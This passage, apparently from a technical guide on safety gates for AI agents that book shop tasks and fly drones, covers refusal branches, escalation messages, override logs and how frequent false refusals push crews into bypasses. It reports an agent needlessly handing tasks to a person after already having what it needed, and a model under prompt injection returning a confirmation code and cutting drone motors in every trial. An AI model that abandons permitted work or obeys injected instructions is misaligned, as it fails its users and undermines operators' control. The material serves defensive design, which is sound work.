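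The strongest evidence for guidance comes from tasks in which agents gave up. Opus made the required change in only 57% of the shop tasks that needed one when it ran without safeguards, and in all of them with Soteria. Without safeguards, it also passed 23 tasks to a person, including one in which it had already looked up everything it needed for an exchange.

A plan for the drone could include a branch for every refusal:

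```
REQUEST TAKE-OFF
    approved                  -> HOVER AT 20 M
    refused                   -> WAIT ON THE GROUND
HOVER AT 20 M
    climb approved            -> INSPECT AT 60 M
    climb refused             -> LAND
INSPECT AT 60 M
    wind above the limit      -> DESCEND AND RETURN
    inspection finished       -> RETURN
```

A proof program could check before take-off that every step has a permitted route to the ground, assuming each command works as described. If a tool's result breaks that assumption, Soteria stops the task. That is acceptable for a booking, but a drone in the air needs a fallback outside the plan, such as the autopilot's own procedure for a lost link or low battery.

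### Escalating to a person

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that handles repeated rejections more safely than Sah and colleagues did. The gate passes a tool call, blocks it or returns feedback on what to correct. If the agent uses up its retries, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history and all the feedback the agent received. In the paper's tests, the gate recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

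A full history is useful for an investigation but too long for someone who must decide quickly. The message should begin with the facts that affect the decision:

```
REQUEST     Take off from pad 2, climb to 60 m, fly for 15 minutes
PROBLEM     No wind reading since 14:02 (now 14:31)
LAST VALUE  4.6 m/s, ten-minute average at 10 m
TRIP VALUE  4.9 m/s
STATE       On the ground, motors off
NEEDED      A new wind measurement, with height and averaging time
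NO ANSWER   Request expires at 14:45, drone stays on the ground
```

The gate should fill in these fields from its own evidence, because if the agent writes the message, a planted instruction could turn it into a persuasive argument for approval. The last line matters because silence must not count as consent. In flight, the gate should start the safe action before alerting the person, since a drone in strong wind may not have time to wait for an answer.

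The person's answer also needs a channel separate from the model. DroneServer sends its confirmation code to the model, and in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, one model under prompt injection returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, each with the drone on the ground. Ramos Silva and Burke propose a button that the operator presses and the model cannot reach, but they have not built it.

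An operator can respond to an escalation by supplying missing data or by overriding the gate. If the wind reading is missing, the operator can measure the wind and enter the result, and the gate can then complete its check. If the gate has a valid reading above the trip value, approving the flight is an override, because the operator accepts a risk that the gate was set to refuse. A second person should confirm an override unless the delay would be dangerous.

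An override should cover one action, expire quickly and leave the trip value unchanged. The log should record:

- who approved the action, when, and for what reason
- the exact command and the drone's state
- the rule that blocked it, with the reading and the trip value
- any new evidence the person used
- what happened afterwards, including the measured wind

The operator can then see which rules people override most often and whether the people overriding them had new evidence. A safe landing after an override doesn't prove that the override was right, just as a month without a crash doesn't justify a higher trip value.

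### How false refusals lead to bypasses

Even a good gate can produce mostly false refusals when unsafe requests are rare. In the earlier invented records, a gate with a trip value of 4.9 m/s approved 0.5% of unsafe cases and refused 21% of safe ones. If only 10 of the next 1,000 requests are unsafe, the gate will refuse nearly all 10, along with about 208 safe requests, so about 95% of its refusals will be false.

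A crew that overrides every refusal will therefore be right 95% of the time, and overriding can easily become a habit. If the crew approves 95% of refused flights without checking the wind, the unsafe-approval rate of the whole system becomes

0.5% + 99.5% × 95% = 95%

The gate still works as designed, but it no longer prevents many unsafe flights. A less strict gate can be safer in practice if people take its refusals seriously. With a trip value of 5.7 m/s, the gate alone approves 4% of unsafe flights. If the crew overrides only one in five of the unsafe flights it refuses, about 23% of unsafe flights go ahead. Improving the measurements is still safer than making the gate less strict.

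Some bypasses don't appear in the override log. A pilot who is tired of refusals may start the drone from a handheld controller or another ground-control program. The operator can find these flights by comparing the autopilot's log with the gate's records. Every take-off should match either an approval or a logged override.
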